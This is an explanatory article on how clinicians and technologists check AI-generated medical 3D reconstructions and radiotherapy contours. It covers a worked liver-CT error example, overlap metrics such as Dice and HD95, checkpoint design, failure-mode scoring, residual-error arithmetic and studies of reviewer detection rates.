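# Human review of automated medical 3D reconstructions: where clinicians check, how the checks are designed and how well they work

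## From scan to 3D model, and who checks it

A medical 3D reconstruction is a model of a patient's anatomy that software computes from images, most often from computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or X-rays. Surgeons use these models to plan operations, cardiologists to assess narrowed arteries, and radiotherapy teams to aim radiation. *Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence in Three-Dimensional Reconstruction of Medical Imaging* (Bannur, Cerdas and colleagues, 2025) describes applications from lung surgery to knee replacement.

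People used to draw most of this anatomy by hand. Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) report in *ESR Essentials*, in a practical guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, that drawing a single tumour or other lesion can take a radiologist from a few minutes to two and a half hours. Neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, now produce a first version, and people's work has shifted from drawing towards checking. How much the checking protects a patient depends a good deal on where in the process it happens and what the checker sees on the screen.

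### One patient's CT, step by step

When a patient's bowel cancer has spread to the liver, a surgeon planning to remove one metastasis needs to know how close it lies to the veins that must be preserved and how much healthy liver will remain.

During acquisition the scanner records the abdomen as a stack of slices, and software arranges them into a grid of small boxes, or voxels, each with one grey value. Suppose the department stores slices 5 mm thick. A vein 4 mm wide that runs level with the slices shares its voxels with the liver tissue around it, the grey values average out, and the vein fades. Volumes drift too. Chupetlovska and colleagues show a small liver metastasis that measures 0.97 cm³ on 5-mm slices and 0.85 cm³ on 1-mm slices, a difference of 12 per cent. For a large one, of about 170 cm³, the difference is under 5 per cent. (These are illustrations from single lesions, so they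 give a feel for the size of the problem and no more.)

Segmentation labels every voxel as liver, tumour, vein or background. In this patient, the program traces the faded vein outwards but misses a centimetre of it, leaving a gap in the vein label.

Next, software wraps each label in a mesh, a surface of small connected triangles that a screen can display and a 3D printer can print. Most pipelines clean up the labels first. One common filter deletes small groups of connected voxels, which Chupetlovska and colleagues suggest as a remedy for stray "floating" voxels. The filter usually helps, but here it deletes the far part of the vein, because the gap has made that part a small, separate group. Smoothing then rounds off the stump, so the vein seems to end naturally on the screen.

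The patient's CT has two phases, an arterial phase shortly after the injection of contrast agent and a later portal venous phase. The program outlined the tumour on the arterial images and the veins on the venous ones, so it has to align the two in one coordinate system, a step called registration. The patient breathed in less deeply the second time, and the alignment leaves the tumour 5 mm from its true position among the veins. Even with perfect alignment, the tumour's boundary would be uncertain, because its apparent size can differ between phases. Chupetlovska and colleagues show a liver metastasis measuring 6.7 cm³ in the arterial phase and 3.0 cm³ in the portal venous phase.

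The software then measures the distance from the tumour to the nearest vein as 21 mm. This is correct for the model, but in the patient, the stretch of vein missing from the model passes 6 mm from the tumour.

The surgeon uses the model to plan a cut through tissue that appears to contain no large vessels. The liver also changes shape once the surgeon frees it from its attachments, so relying on the model for the liver's current shape adds a new error to those already in the model.

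A reviewer who sees only the finished model is unlikely to catch this error, because a smooth, tapering vein looks normal. If the same reviewer scrolls through the original slices with the outline laid over them, they can see that the vein continues past the point where the label stops.

### Why radiotherapy contours belong here

In radiotherapy the model is usually a set of closed curves, called contours, one on each slice. Stacked up, the contours enclose a solid shape, so they are a 3D reconstruction even if nobody renders them as a coloured surface. Planning software uses that shape to calculate how much radiation reaches the tissue inside it. The tissue to irradiate is the target volume, and a healthy organ that the beams should spare is an organ at risk. If the contour of a target volume is 5 mm too tight on ten neighbouring slices, a slab of tumour may receive too little dose.

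Radiotherapy contours also leave a much better record than surgical models do. Hospitals contour the target for a large share of the patients they irradiate and store the contours with the treatment plan, whereas a surgeon who glances at a liver model and then operates seldom leaves a comparable record. A second expert can outline the same scan later, and the planning software can calculate how the differences between the outlines affect the dose. Chupetlovska and colleagues cite radiotherapy studies in which a written protocol reduced both the clinical target volume (the visible tumour plus the tissue where doctors suspect microscopic spread) and the differences between readers. In other studies they cite, an atlas, consensus guidelines and training sessions brought people's outlines closer to those of experts.

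Findings from radiotherapy largely apply to checking segmentation, because in both cases a person looks at an outline on a slice and decides whether it follows the anatomy. They apply poorly to smoothing faults in a mesh. A radiotherapy reviewer also normally works on the slices, while a surgeon may see only the rendered surface, so it is risky to assume that the surgeon will catch as many errors.

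### Measuring how well two shapes agree

Studies of review need some way to express how wrong a model is. They usually compare it with a reference standard, the segmentation that the study treats as correct. Call the reference shape A and the software's shape B. The Dice coefficient is

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the volume of A and |A ∩ B| the volume that the shapes share. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical shapes.

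In the liver example, the patient's whole vein tree might have a volume of 50 ml and a surface of 250 cm². The lost stretch, including the gap, is a tube 4 mm wide and 40 mm long, with a volume of about 0.5 ml. If the software got everything else exactly right, the shared volume is 49.5 ml and Dice is 2 × 49.5 / (50 + 49.5), or 0.995. If the study scored the liver and its veins together as one object of 1,500 ml, Dice would be 0.9998. A reconstruction can therefore score above 0.90, which Bannur and colleagues found to be common for deep-learning models, and still be missing a vein.

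Surface Dice compares surfaces rather than volumes. It adds the area of each surface that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other, then divides by the total area of both. With a tolerance of 2 mm, the missing vein reduces the matching area by slightly under 5 cm² out of a total of nearly 500 cm², so surface Dice is 0.99 and also fails to reveal the error.

The Hausdorff distance does detect the lost vein. It is the largest distance from any point on either surface to the nearest point on the other. The tip of the lost vein lies 40 mm from the stump, so the Hausdorff distance is 40 mm, provided no other vein passes nearer. But a single stray voxel 40 mm from the tree would give the same result. To avoid this, many studies use HD95, which takes the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum. In the example, the lost vein makes up only about 2 per cent of the reference surface,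 so HD95 ignores it too and is zero.

Size distorts Dice in the other direction for small structures. If the outline of a round tumour is 1 mm too tight all the way around, Dice is 0.97 for a tumour 100 mm across but 0.68 for one 10 mm across. A small tumour may therefore score low even when the border error is tolerable, and a large organ may score very high despite a border error that is not.

All of these measures also depend on who made the reference. Experts who outline the same structure on the same scan differ from one another, and researchers can measure this inter-observer variability with the same formulas. If two experts reach a Dice of only 0.80 against each other on a ragged tumour, a program that scores 0.82 against one of them is within the range of human disagreement, and the score cannot show whether it did better than the other expert. Chupetlovska and colleagues note that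 agreement tends to be higher for large, well-defined organs than for small or irregular lesions, and that the acceptable amount of disagreement depends on the clinical purpose. Experts are unlikely to disagree about whether the lost vein exists, though they might disagree about the last millimetre of its wall.

### Training, checking and auditing

Developers and hospitals use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, for work that protects different patients or sometimes no particular patient.

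In a Toronto breast MRI study, Khanbhai, Di Nardo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Care*, used human corrections to train the programs that outlined structures for 3D models. They built models of the breast, the fibroglandular tissue inside it and the tumour from 120 past scans. They used two MRI sequences, one that shows the anatomy well and one that shows the tumour after contrast injection. They aligned the sequences by registration, segmented each separately and merged the results. A breast clinician with five years' experience edited the program's outlines of the breast and its glandular tissue slice by slice, and the team retrained the program on the edited version. For tumours, the team outlined only the top, middle and bottom slices by hand. A second program filled in the rest, the same clinician corrected its mistakes, and the team trained the final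 tumour model on the corrected shapes.

The resulting Dice scores were 0.97 for the whole breast, 0.96 for fibroglandular tissue and 0.82 for tumours. On normalised surface distance, a common name for surface Dice, the breast and tumour scores were much closer, at 0.94 and 0.92, which is consistent with the effect of size on Dice. However, the reference standard appears to consist largely of software-generated outlines that one clinician corrected. This may inflate the software's scores, and it provides no measure of inter-observer variability.

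Khanbhai and colleagues also showed four of the models to eight breast surgical oncologists, who thought they would help with planning and with finding the way during surgery. The oncologists worried that the model can mislead a surgeon about where the tumour sits, because patients lie face down for breast MRI. Dice scores don't measure this problem. Nobody in the study approved a model before that patient's operation. The clinician's corrections improved the program during training, but nobody corrected the models it produced afterwards. The study therefore provides evidence about how well the software segments, but it didn't test how well people catch the software's mistakes.

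Checking each patient's result is different because a person must accept it, correct it or send it back before anyone acts on it. This kind of check could have rescued the liver patient.

In an audit, someone takes a sample of finished cases, compares the models with the scans or with what surgeons found, and looks for patterns, such as a vessel that the software keeps missing after an update. An audit comes too late for the patients in the sample, unless someone can still change their treatment, but it can protect later patients. Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend that departments track Dice and the time radiologists spend on adjustments. Adjustment time is hard to interpret because it falls when the software improves but also when reviewers trust the software too much, which is known as automation bias.

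Checking and auditing are both oversight of clinical output. Correcting training labels is part of manufacturing the software, even when a skilled clinician does it. A single correction may serve both purposes, repairing one patient's model today and training next year's software. It counts as oversight if that patient's result was held until the correction was made.

### Who does the checking

Hospitals divide the work in different ways, so job titles are only a partial guide to who does what. The division below shows what each person typically sees and is likely to overlook.

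| Reviewer | Usually has on the screen | Well placed to catch | May overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologist in a hospital 3D lab | Scan, outlines and measurements, for many patients a day | Broken vessels, measurements at the wrong level, departures from protocol | Whether the model answers the surgeon's question |
| Supplier's analyst | Scan and model in the supplier's own editing software | Faults that this software makes often | Anything in the patient's history or earlier scans |
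| Radiologist | The full examination, often with earlier ones | Disease that the software took for normal tissue, or the reverse | Faults that arise after segmentation, such as excessive smoothing |
| Surgeon | The finished model and the plan for the operation | Anatomy that makes no sense for the planned procedure | A plausible model with a vessel missing, if the slices stay closed |
| Radiation oncologist | Contours on the planning scan, with pathology and treatment aims | A target volume that leaves out likely tumour spread | Small faults in the many contours of healthy organs |
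| Medical physicist | Contours, registration and calculated dose | Misalignment, stray contours, implausible volumes | Whether the tissue inside an outline really is tumour |

Technologists may do more of the "clinician review" than anyone else, though they get the least attention in discussions of it. At Banner Health, a US hospital group, the 3D lab carries out about 95 per cent of advanced post-processing, according to its technical director, Kimberly Hatch, who was interviewed for *Leveraging IT and AI to transform 3D imaging lab workflows* in the trade magazine Radiology Business. "My job is to check the AI," she said. Five full-time staff handle some 400 examinations a week. If each works 40 hours, they have an average of half an hour for all the work on an examination, including the check. Planning scans for heart-valve replacement could take three hours when she started and now take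 about 25 minutes.

Hatch's test of quality is that nobody should be able to tell which technologist processed a case. This is a sensible aim for measurements used to size an artificial valve, but it tests only consistency. Five technologists who all accepted the same faulty outline would pass.

The radiologist and the surgeon know things the lab doesn't, but they see the model later, often in a more finished form. Radiotherapy divides the work more naturally. The oncologist decides what the outline should contain, and the physicist checks how it affects the geometry and the dose. Neither can do the other's job. For example, a physicist may find no fault in the shape or alignment of a contour that surrounds the wrong mass.

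### Review inside a supplier's pipeline: Heartflow

Some hospitals never see the first version of a model, because the company that makes it has its own staff correct it before delivery. Heartflow, a Californian company, is the best-known example. It builds a model of the coronary arteries from a CT scan and calculates fractional flow reserve (FFR), a measure of how far a narrowing reduces blood flow to the heart muscle. A value of 1.0 is normal, and 0.80 or below may be significant. Cardiologists otherwise measure FFR by passing a pressure-sensing wire into the artery.

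According to Heartflow's clinical dossier (2025), analysts first check whether the incoming scan is of adequate quality. Algorithms then extract the arteries and build the model, which analysts compare with the scan and edit where they think it necessary. The software simulates maximal blood flow only after this review, solving the equations of fluid motion and assigning an FFR value to every point in the model. Heartflow reports that the whole process takes less than two hours on average.

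The edit comes before the calculation because small errors in the outline can cause larger errors in the result. In smooth flow through a straight tube, resistance rises with the inverse fourth power of the diameter, so an outline that makes the channel 10 per cent too narrow raises the calculated resistance by about 52 per cent. Diseased arteries are more complicated than straight tubes, but small errors can still grow. After the calculation, a cardiologist sees a coloured artery with 0.78 beside it and can't tell from the number whether a wall was misplaced.

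Heartflow cites two studies as evidence for the process. In a study by Gaur and colleagues, two analysts processed the same scans without knowing each other's results, and their values agreed about as well as repeated wire measurements do. In the NXT trial, with 254 patients at ten centres, the calculated FFR classified 86 per cent of vessels correctly against the wire measurement, compared with 65 per cent for reading the CT alone. Both results are reassuring about the product as a whole, though the summary comes from the company that sells it. Neither separates the analysts' edits from the algorithms' work, so they don't show how many faults the analysts find or introduce.

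The FDA (2025), the US medical-device regulator, cleared version 4.0 of the software in July 2025. The clearance summary lists "semi-automated" tools for extracting the anatomy and a display of the CT images for confirming the extracted model. It also lists "automation of internal quality controls functions" as a change from the previous version, without specifying which functions. It does not mention analysts, but US rules for this class of device, as reproduced in Innolitics' *HeartFlow Analysis*, require consistency tests with several qualified operators who follow the real production procedure.

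A clinician at the hospital is the second reviewer. The FDA summary lists clinician review before use as a safety feature, and Heartflow's statement of intended use tells clinicians to consider the result alongside the patient's history, symptoms and other tests. The clinician mostly checks whether the result fits the patient, while the analyst checks whether the model fits the scan. A cardiologist might well reject an FFR value that conflicts with everything else about a patient, but would probably accept a wrong value that is consistent with the other findings. Heartflow also uses the analysts' input to train its algorithms further.

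The arrangement is changing. According to a MarketBeat account of its March 2026 earnings call, Heartflow plans "Autonomous Processing", with a single verification step and a final human quality check. The company expected a first rollout later in 2026 and a wider one over several years from 2027. In its third-quarter results, Heartflow (2026) credits AI with making its production team more productive but also records the cost of hiring and training people for that team, so staff were evidently still involved in production that autumn. In an October announcement, Heartflow (2026) promises "final quality-reviewed analyses instantly upon order". If a person still reviews the analyses, they presumably do so before the doctor places the order.

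These 2026 statements don't make clear whether the one remaining human check will come before or after the blood flow calculation. If it comes before, an analyst could still compare the model's artery wall with the scan and correct it, much as in the 2025 workflow. If it comes after, the analyst would start from a finished map of FFR values, and any correction to the wall would require rerunning the calculation.

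## What makes a checkpoint work

A checkpoint stops processing until a person accepts, corrects or rejects the result. The best place for one in the liver example is right after segmentation, before clean-up hides the gap in the vein. Pausing the software is easy, but whether the pause protects anyone depends on what the reviewer can find out and do before processing resumes.

### The parts of a checkpoint

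A reviewer needs a specific question. Reviewers can answer "Is this model acceptable?" after a glance, but to answer "Does each vein near the tumour run as far in the label as it does on the scan?" they have to follow the veins one at a time, which would probably have exposed the gap. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes similarly specific checks for the Radiation Planning Assistant, contouring and planning software that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas is developing for hospitals with few resources. The therapist who reviews the incoming CT answers six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the number of slices is right and whether the field of view is wide enough. If any answer is "no", the scan does not go on to planning.

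Adding questions to a checklist doesn't always make it more effective. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, physicists and trainees caught more errors in automated treatment plans with a checklist than without one, but they strongly disliked its length. A much shorter version improved detection about as much.

The reviewer also needs the right evidence to answer the question. Checking the vein requires the original slices with the outline laid over them, and checking the tumour's position among the veins requires both phases of the CT. The format matters too. Nealon and colleagues gave physicists a PDF of the contoured slices, and the physicists said errors were easier to overlook there than in their planning software.

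A checkpoint also depends on the reviewers' competence. At Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, oncologists review each other's head and neck radiotherapy outlines, sometimes with a neuroradiologist present. According to *The impact of neuroradiology collaboration in head and neck cancer radiotherapy*, they changed 55 per cent of plans when the neuroradiologist was there and 33 per cent when not. The rate of major changes to the outline of the visible tumour was 38 per cent with the neuroradiologist and 9 per cent without. The researchers did not assign the neuroradiologist to cases at random, but the difference persisted after they allowed for diagnosis and treating consultant.

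Review time is easy to forget, although it can easily be estimated from the number of images. A liver CT with 1-mm slices may have 250 images. At two seconds each, one pass takes over eight minutes, and following several branching veins takes more than one pass.

Some reviewers notice a fault and let it through because they don't think it is their place to reject it. Several physicists in Nealon and colleagues' study were uneasy about questioning the software or the physicians' clinical judgement. The meetings in *Head and neck radiotherapy quality assurance conference for dedicated review* addressed this by making the treating physician responsible for carrying out any major change the group recommended and letting the physician decide about minor ones.

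A rejected case has to return to the step where the fault arose, and every later step has to run again. If a technologist reconnects the liver vein but nobody rebuilds the mesh and repeats the measurement, the surgeon still reads a clearance of 21 mm. Correcting a fault early leaves fewer steps to repeat. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, oncologists review head and neck outlines before anyone calculates a plan. Hesse, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Review of Head and Neck Cancer Planning Target Volumes*, report that outlines with major changes were reviewed again at a later meeting.

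A checkpoint should also leave a record of what the reviewer saw, changed and decided. *Radiotherapy target volume definition and peer review* (2022), from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, includes a template for recording peer-review outcomes. A good record can improve the check. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) describes a program at the Cleveland Clinic that began with 15 automatic checks of each treatment plan and grew to 27 as staff discovered new kinds of error. Planners must run the program before they can prepare the plan document. Reported planning errors fell from 3.4 to 1.5 per 100 plans, but the clinic was also standardising its documents and using written checklists, so the program may account for only part of the fall.

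A checkpoint that consists of a rotating 3D liver and an "Approve" button gives the reviewer no question to answer and no slices to look at. Anyone with a login can approve the case in two seconds, whatever they know about liver veins. If the reviewer can't send the case back to someone, the only alternative to approval is to leave it stuck. The record shows only who pressed the button and when. The physicists in Nealon and colleagues' study had much more to work with, but they often treated contour approval as a chore that moved the case along, and in the final round of testing none of them noticed that slices were missing.

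### Deciding where to stop

No department can afford a full checkpoint after every step. Failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers and hospitals use to rank risks, helps a team choose. The team lists the ways each step can go wrong and scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. Confusingly, a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to detect. The product of the scores is the risk priority number:

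risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

Nealon and colleagues scored possible errors by the Radiation Planning Assistant. A wrongly drawn target contour scores 5 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 6 for detectability, which multiply to a risk priority number of 270. If the software misplaces the isocentre, the point in the body where the treatment beams are aimed, the scores are 9, 3 and 3, and the risk priority number is 81. A misplaced isocentre is worse for the patient because the beams may hit the wrong tissue. But checking the contour takes priority because the team expected isocentre errors to be less frequent and easier to spot.

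A checkpoint mostly lowers the third score, which rates how hard a fault is to detect. If a review right after contouring made a bad target contour as easy to spot as a misplaced isocentre, the contour fault's risk priority number would drop from 270 to 135. This is a forecast, and someone still has to test whether reviewers find the fault.

Multiplying the scores is also crude, because they are ranks, and a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4. A frequent nuisance scored 3 × 9 × 3 also comes to 81, the same as beams aimed at the wrong place. A team would do well to review every high-severity failure separately, whatever its product.

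Nealon and another group of colleagues had published the full analysis of the software a year earlier, listing 290 possible failures. De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, point out that the largest group of these concerned the steps in which people edit, review and upload contours. Editing and reviewing contours can therefore introduce errors as well as remove them.

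### How many errors remain after review

A technologist in a hurry may erase a thin vein that looks like noise or save an edit to the wrong label. Review therefore does some harm as well as good, and when the benefit outweighs the harm can be worked out.

Let p be the share of cases that are faulty before review. Let s be the share of those faulty cases that the reviewer catches and somebody repairs, and h the share of correct cases that review damages. Out of all cases, p(1 − s) start faulty and stay faulty, while (1 − p)h start correct and end up faulty. The residual error, the share of cases still wrong after review, is the sum:

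residual error = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)h

A faulty case counts towards s only if it is properly repaired. If a reviewer flags 90 per cent of faulty cases and the lab properly repairs half of those, s is 45 per cent.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 72 per cent and h is 1 per cent. The 72 per cent comes from an experiment that counted errors and not cases (described under "Checking the segmentation"), and the 1 per cent is a guess. If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, review repairs 72 of them but damages 9 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 37 faulty models (28 unrepaired and 9 damaged), so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent.

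If the software improves until only 10 of the 1,000 models are faulty, the same review repairs about 7 of them and damages about 10 of the 990 correct ones. The error rate rises from 1 per cent before review to about 1.3 per cent after it.

Review breaks even when it repairs as many cases as it damages:

ps = (1 − p)h, or p = h / (s + h)

With the values above, the review breaks even when the software's error rate, p, is about 1.4 per cent. Below that rate, it introduces more faults than it repairs. Counting all faults equally may undervalue the review, however, since a missed vein can matter far more than a slightly dented liver surface. If each repaired fault were ten times as serious as each new one, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.14 per cent.

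Hardly anyone measures h. False alarms hint at its size, because a reviewer who sees faults in correct cases may go on to change them. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (2026) by Court, Douglas and colleagues, three physicists found every wrong safety margin in a set of automated prostate plans, but they also flagged between 37 and 87 per cent of the correct cases. A false alarm does not harm the model if a second person checks the case and leaves it unchanged. But if even one false alarm in twenty led to a harmful edit, the physicist with the fewest false alarms would have an h of nearly 2 per cent.

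### Why an average Dice score doesn't give p

Developers nearly always publish an average Dice coefficient but only sometimes the share of cases that failed, p. Readers can infer very little about p from the average. For example, two programs tested on 100 scans each would both average 0.88 if one scored 0.88 every time and the other scored 0.90 on 95 scans and 0.50 on five. If a usable outline needs a score of at least 0.80, p is zero for the first program and 5 per cent for the second.

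Oviedo, Lopez–Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking robustness of automated CT pancreas segmentation*, had four people outline the pancreas, a thin organ of variable shape, on each of 100 test scans. On average scores, the best program was practically as good as a person, with a Dice of 0.88 against 0.89 for the human outlines and a surface Dice of 0.77 against 0.75.

Oviedo and colleagues then counted how many of the programs' outlines scored above the lowest human performance. The programs mostly still fell short of people, because they outlined a minority of scans badly. After people revised the outliers that a selection method had flagged as uncertain, 99 per cent of outlines scored above the human minimum. Revision took an average of about a minute and a half per case. The share before revision isn't in the published abstract, so the size of the gain is unclear. The test scans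 came from people with no known pancreatic disease, and a pancreas distorted by a tumour may well be harder to outline.

Published statistics sometimes hint at the bad cases. *Large-Scale Multi-Center CT and MRI Segmentation of Pancreas with Deep Learning* (2024) also reports an average Dice of 0.88 on CT. The median HD95 was 3.2 mm, but the mean was 5.1 mm and the standard deviation 8.4 mm. Since a distance can't be negative, a mean this far above the median, with an even larger standard deviation, points to a few outlines that were far off.

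To estimate p, a department has to decide what would make a model unfit for its purpose and then count the failures. A Dice threshold isn't always enough, because the liver model without its vein would pass almost any threshold. If a department checks n cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence). With no failures in 100 cases, that limit is 3 per cent, which is above the illustrative break-even of 1.4 per cent. Showing that p is below the break-even would take about 220 cases in a row without a failure.

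### What second checks have found

The largest set of figures on what a second look changes comes from peer review of radiotherapy outlines. Hesse and colleagues recorded 511 consecutive head and neck cases that nine specialists discussed at weekly meetings. The outlines were planning target volumes, meaning the target plus a margin for movement and positioning. The group recommended changes in 31.5 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 38.5 per cent (22.5 per cent major and 16 per cent minor) when Hesse and colleagues excluded 137 short palliative courses and repeat scans, which presumably gave the group less to discuss.

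The 38.5 per cent is the share of cases in a selected group for which colleagues recommended changes. De Biase et al. quote it without mentioning the exclusions and describe the cases as having "needed" changes. They also present it as evidence about manual outlines, so it can't be used as the error rate of a segmentation program.

The meetings led to findings that checking the outline against the slices would have missed. The group asked for further biopsies or imaging in 45 cases, and 40 patients had them. The results showed tumour in 13 patients, four of whom had surgery instead of going straight to radiotherapy.

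Yields are much lower at other sites. *Does Peer Review of Radiation Plans Affect Clinical Care?*, a review by Brunskill and colleagues, pooled 11 publications with 11,491 cases. According to *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology*, the review found that peer review changed about 11 per cent of cases and made major changes to about 2 per cent. Hesse and colleagues cite the same review for the range across tumour sites, from 4.5 per cent of breast cases to 65.7 per cent of head and neck cases.

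It would be a mistake to use any of these yields as p or as s. The yield is the share of cases in which reviewers ask for a change, rightly or wrongly:

yield = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A yield of 38.5 per cent could mean that half the outlines were faulty and reviewers flagged 77 per cent of those, with no false alarms. It could also mean that a tenth were faulty and reviewers flagged all of them, along with about a third of the good ones. Without a reference standard, it is impossible to tell which happened. Experts disagree about where a tumour ends, so some of the changes probably replaced one reasonable outline with another.

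In the physics check, a medical physicist goes through the finished treatment plan and chart. The best-known estimate of how many incidents this check could detect comes from *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012). Ford, Terezakis and colleagues took incident reports from two academic clinics, including 292 with the potential for serious harm, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each incident. The physics check could have detected 63 per cent, and no other check reached 50 per cent. Later papers, including *Development and validation of a checklist*, quote the 63 per cent as if physicists had caught that many. The figure is better read as an estimated upper limit, which a physicist would reach by never missing anything the check could reveal.

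A check can catch far fewer errors than it could in principle detect. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined 356 potentially serious near misses that had arisen before the physics check. They judged that the check had detected or could have detected 180 of them, about half. Of those 180, 125 went through the check, and physicists caught 47 (38 per cent of the 125). Incident systems contain only errors that someone noticed and reported, so the true detection rate could be different.

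Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) avoided that problem in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* by seeding six mock charts with 17 kinds of error and having eight physicists review them. The physicists caught 67 per cent of the errors. This is much higher than 38 per cent, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the mix of errors was different and each mock chart contained several errors, unlike charts in ordinary practice.

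### Rare faults are easier to miss

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools among other objects in a simple imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

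Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that radiologists also missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary breast screening, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

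Not every experiment finds a prevalence effect. *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur et al., 2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2 and 28 per cent and found no significant change in accuracy. But it measured accuracy across all possible thresholds for calling an image abnormal, and later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that prevalence mostly shifts the threshold. When targets are rare, people become less willing to say "yes", so they miss more and raise fewer false alarms, which can happen without changing accuracy as Gur and colleagues measured it.

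Looking for a gap in a vein label is also a visual search, so the effect probably carries over to 3D models, though its size may differ. If it does, the reviewer's s would fall as software improves and p falls. In the earlier example with 1 per cent of models faulty, a drop in s from 72 to 50 per cent would leave 1.5 per cent faulty after review instead of 1.3. Fewer false alarms might also lower h, which would reduce that share.

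It also means that seeded-error tests tend to overstate the share of faults that reviewers catch in practice. Court and colleagues deliberately made 5 of their 20 plans faulty. A small study can hardly avoid such a high fault rate, because at one fault per hundred cases it would need 2,000 cases to collect 20 faults. But sensitivity measured when a quarter of the cases are faulty is likely to be higher than in a clinic where one in a hundred is.

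### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers work separately and each misses 28 per cent of faults, together they will miss about 8 per cent (28 per cent of 28 per cent) only if their misses are independent. Independence here means that a fault the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second to find.

That is unlikely, because some faults are hard for everybody. Say half of all faults are easy and each reviewer misses 6 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50 per cent. The average is still 28 per cent. Both reviewers miss 0.36 per cent of the easy faults and 25 per cent of the hard ones, which comes to about 13 per cent overall. In general, for two similar reviewers who don't influence each other:

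share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate between faults

In the worst case, 28 per cent of faults are invisible on the reviewers' screen, so ten reviewers would miss the same 28 per cent as two.

Physicists reviewing Gopan and colleagues' mock charts caught one kind of isocentre error in 93 per cent of reviews and another kind in 38 per cent. None of the handful who reviewed a plan that used the wrong CT dataset noticed the error. Because so few reviewed it, the true detection rate could be as high as 39 per cent, but adding one more physicist with the same habits would still be a poor defence against it.

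A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval is even less independent. It helps to give the second reviewer different evidence. In the liver example, a technologist could trace the veins on the slices while a radiologist compares the model with an earlier scan. Ford and colleagues' incidents suggest that varying the checks helps up to a limit. Seven different checks together could have detected 97 per cent of the incidents, and adding more of the 15 checks did not raise the figure because none of them could have detected the rest.

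A second review also creates another opportunity to damage a correct case. The table uses the residual-error formula with s = 72 per cent throughout. The two-review figures assume that the reviews are fully independent and that the second reviewer also catches 72 per cent of the cases the first one damaged.

| Faulty before review | After one review, h = 1% | After two reviews, h = 1% | After one review, h = 0.1% |
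|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

With h at 1 per cent, further reviews move the error rate towards the break-even value of 1.4 per cent, whether it starts above or below. A second reviewer is worth adding if the software is often wrong, but once fewer than about 5 per cent of models are faulty, a department would gain more by stopping its one reviewer from spoiling good models. It could do this by showing every edit beside the original outline before anyone accepts it. The Radiation Planning Assistant does something similar with a report that highlights the contours people have edited.

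## Checking the scan and the instructions

The liver model in the opening example began to go wrong before the segmentation program ran, when the department stored the CT in slices 5 mm thick. Someone who checked the slice thickness first could have asked for thinner images, but perhaps only for a short time. Abramson, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Imaging Guidelines for 3-D Modeling of Pediatric Solid Tumors*, note that some hospitals keep the thin images only on the scanner and soon delete them. Many input faults that are easy to fix on the day of the scan are difficult or impossible to fix later.

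### What to verify before processing

| Verify | A model built on the fault | Why the fault is hard to see later |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and scan date | An accurate model of someone else, or of the patient before the tumour grew | Outlines match the slices, because both come from the wrong scan |
| Side and orientation | A mirror image | A mirrored left knee looks like a right knee |
| Body region | Missing organs, or labels on the wrong structures | The labels may still have plausible shapes |
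| Field of view | An organ or body outline with its edge missing | Smoothing can round off the flat face |
| Slice thickness | Stair-steps, broken vessels, holes in thin bone | Smoothing removes the steps but leaves the vessels broken |
| Contrast phase | Vessels that stop short or don't appear | A vessel that never showed on the scan leaves no visible gap |
| Motion | Blurred, doubled or stepped walls | A false narrowing can look like disease |
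| Metal | Spikes and holes near an implant | After manual clean-up, guessed surfaces look like recorded ones |
| Missing slices | An organ that is too short or has a gap | If the software closes the gap, the organ looks whole |
| The request | A correct model of the wrong structures | The model agrees with the scan |

A program can do some of this work. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Radiation Planning Assistant checks the patient's orientation and the body region. It reads the information stored with the scan and aligns the scan with a whole-body CT to determine whether the images show, say, a head or a pelvis. The alignment can't identify the patient, so somebody still has to compare names and dates.

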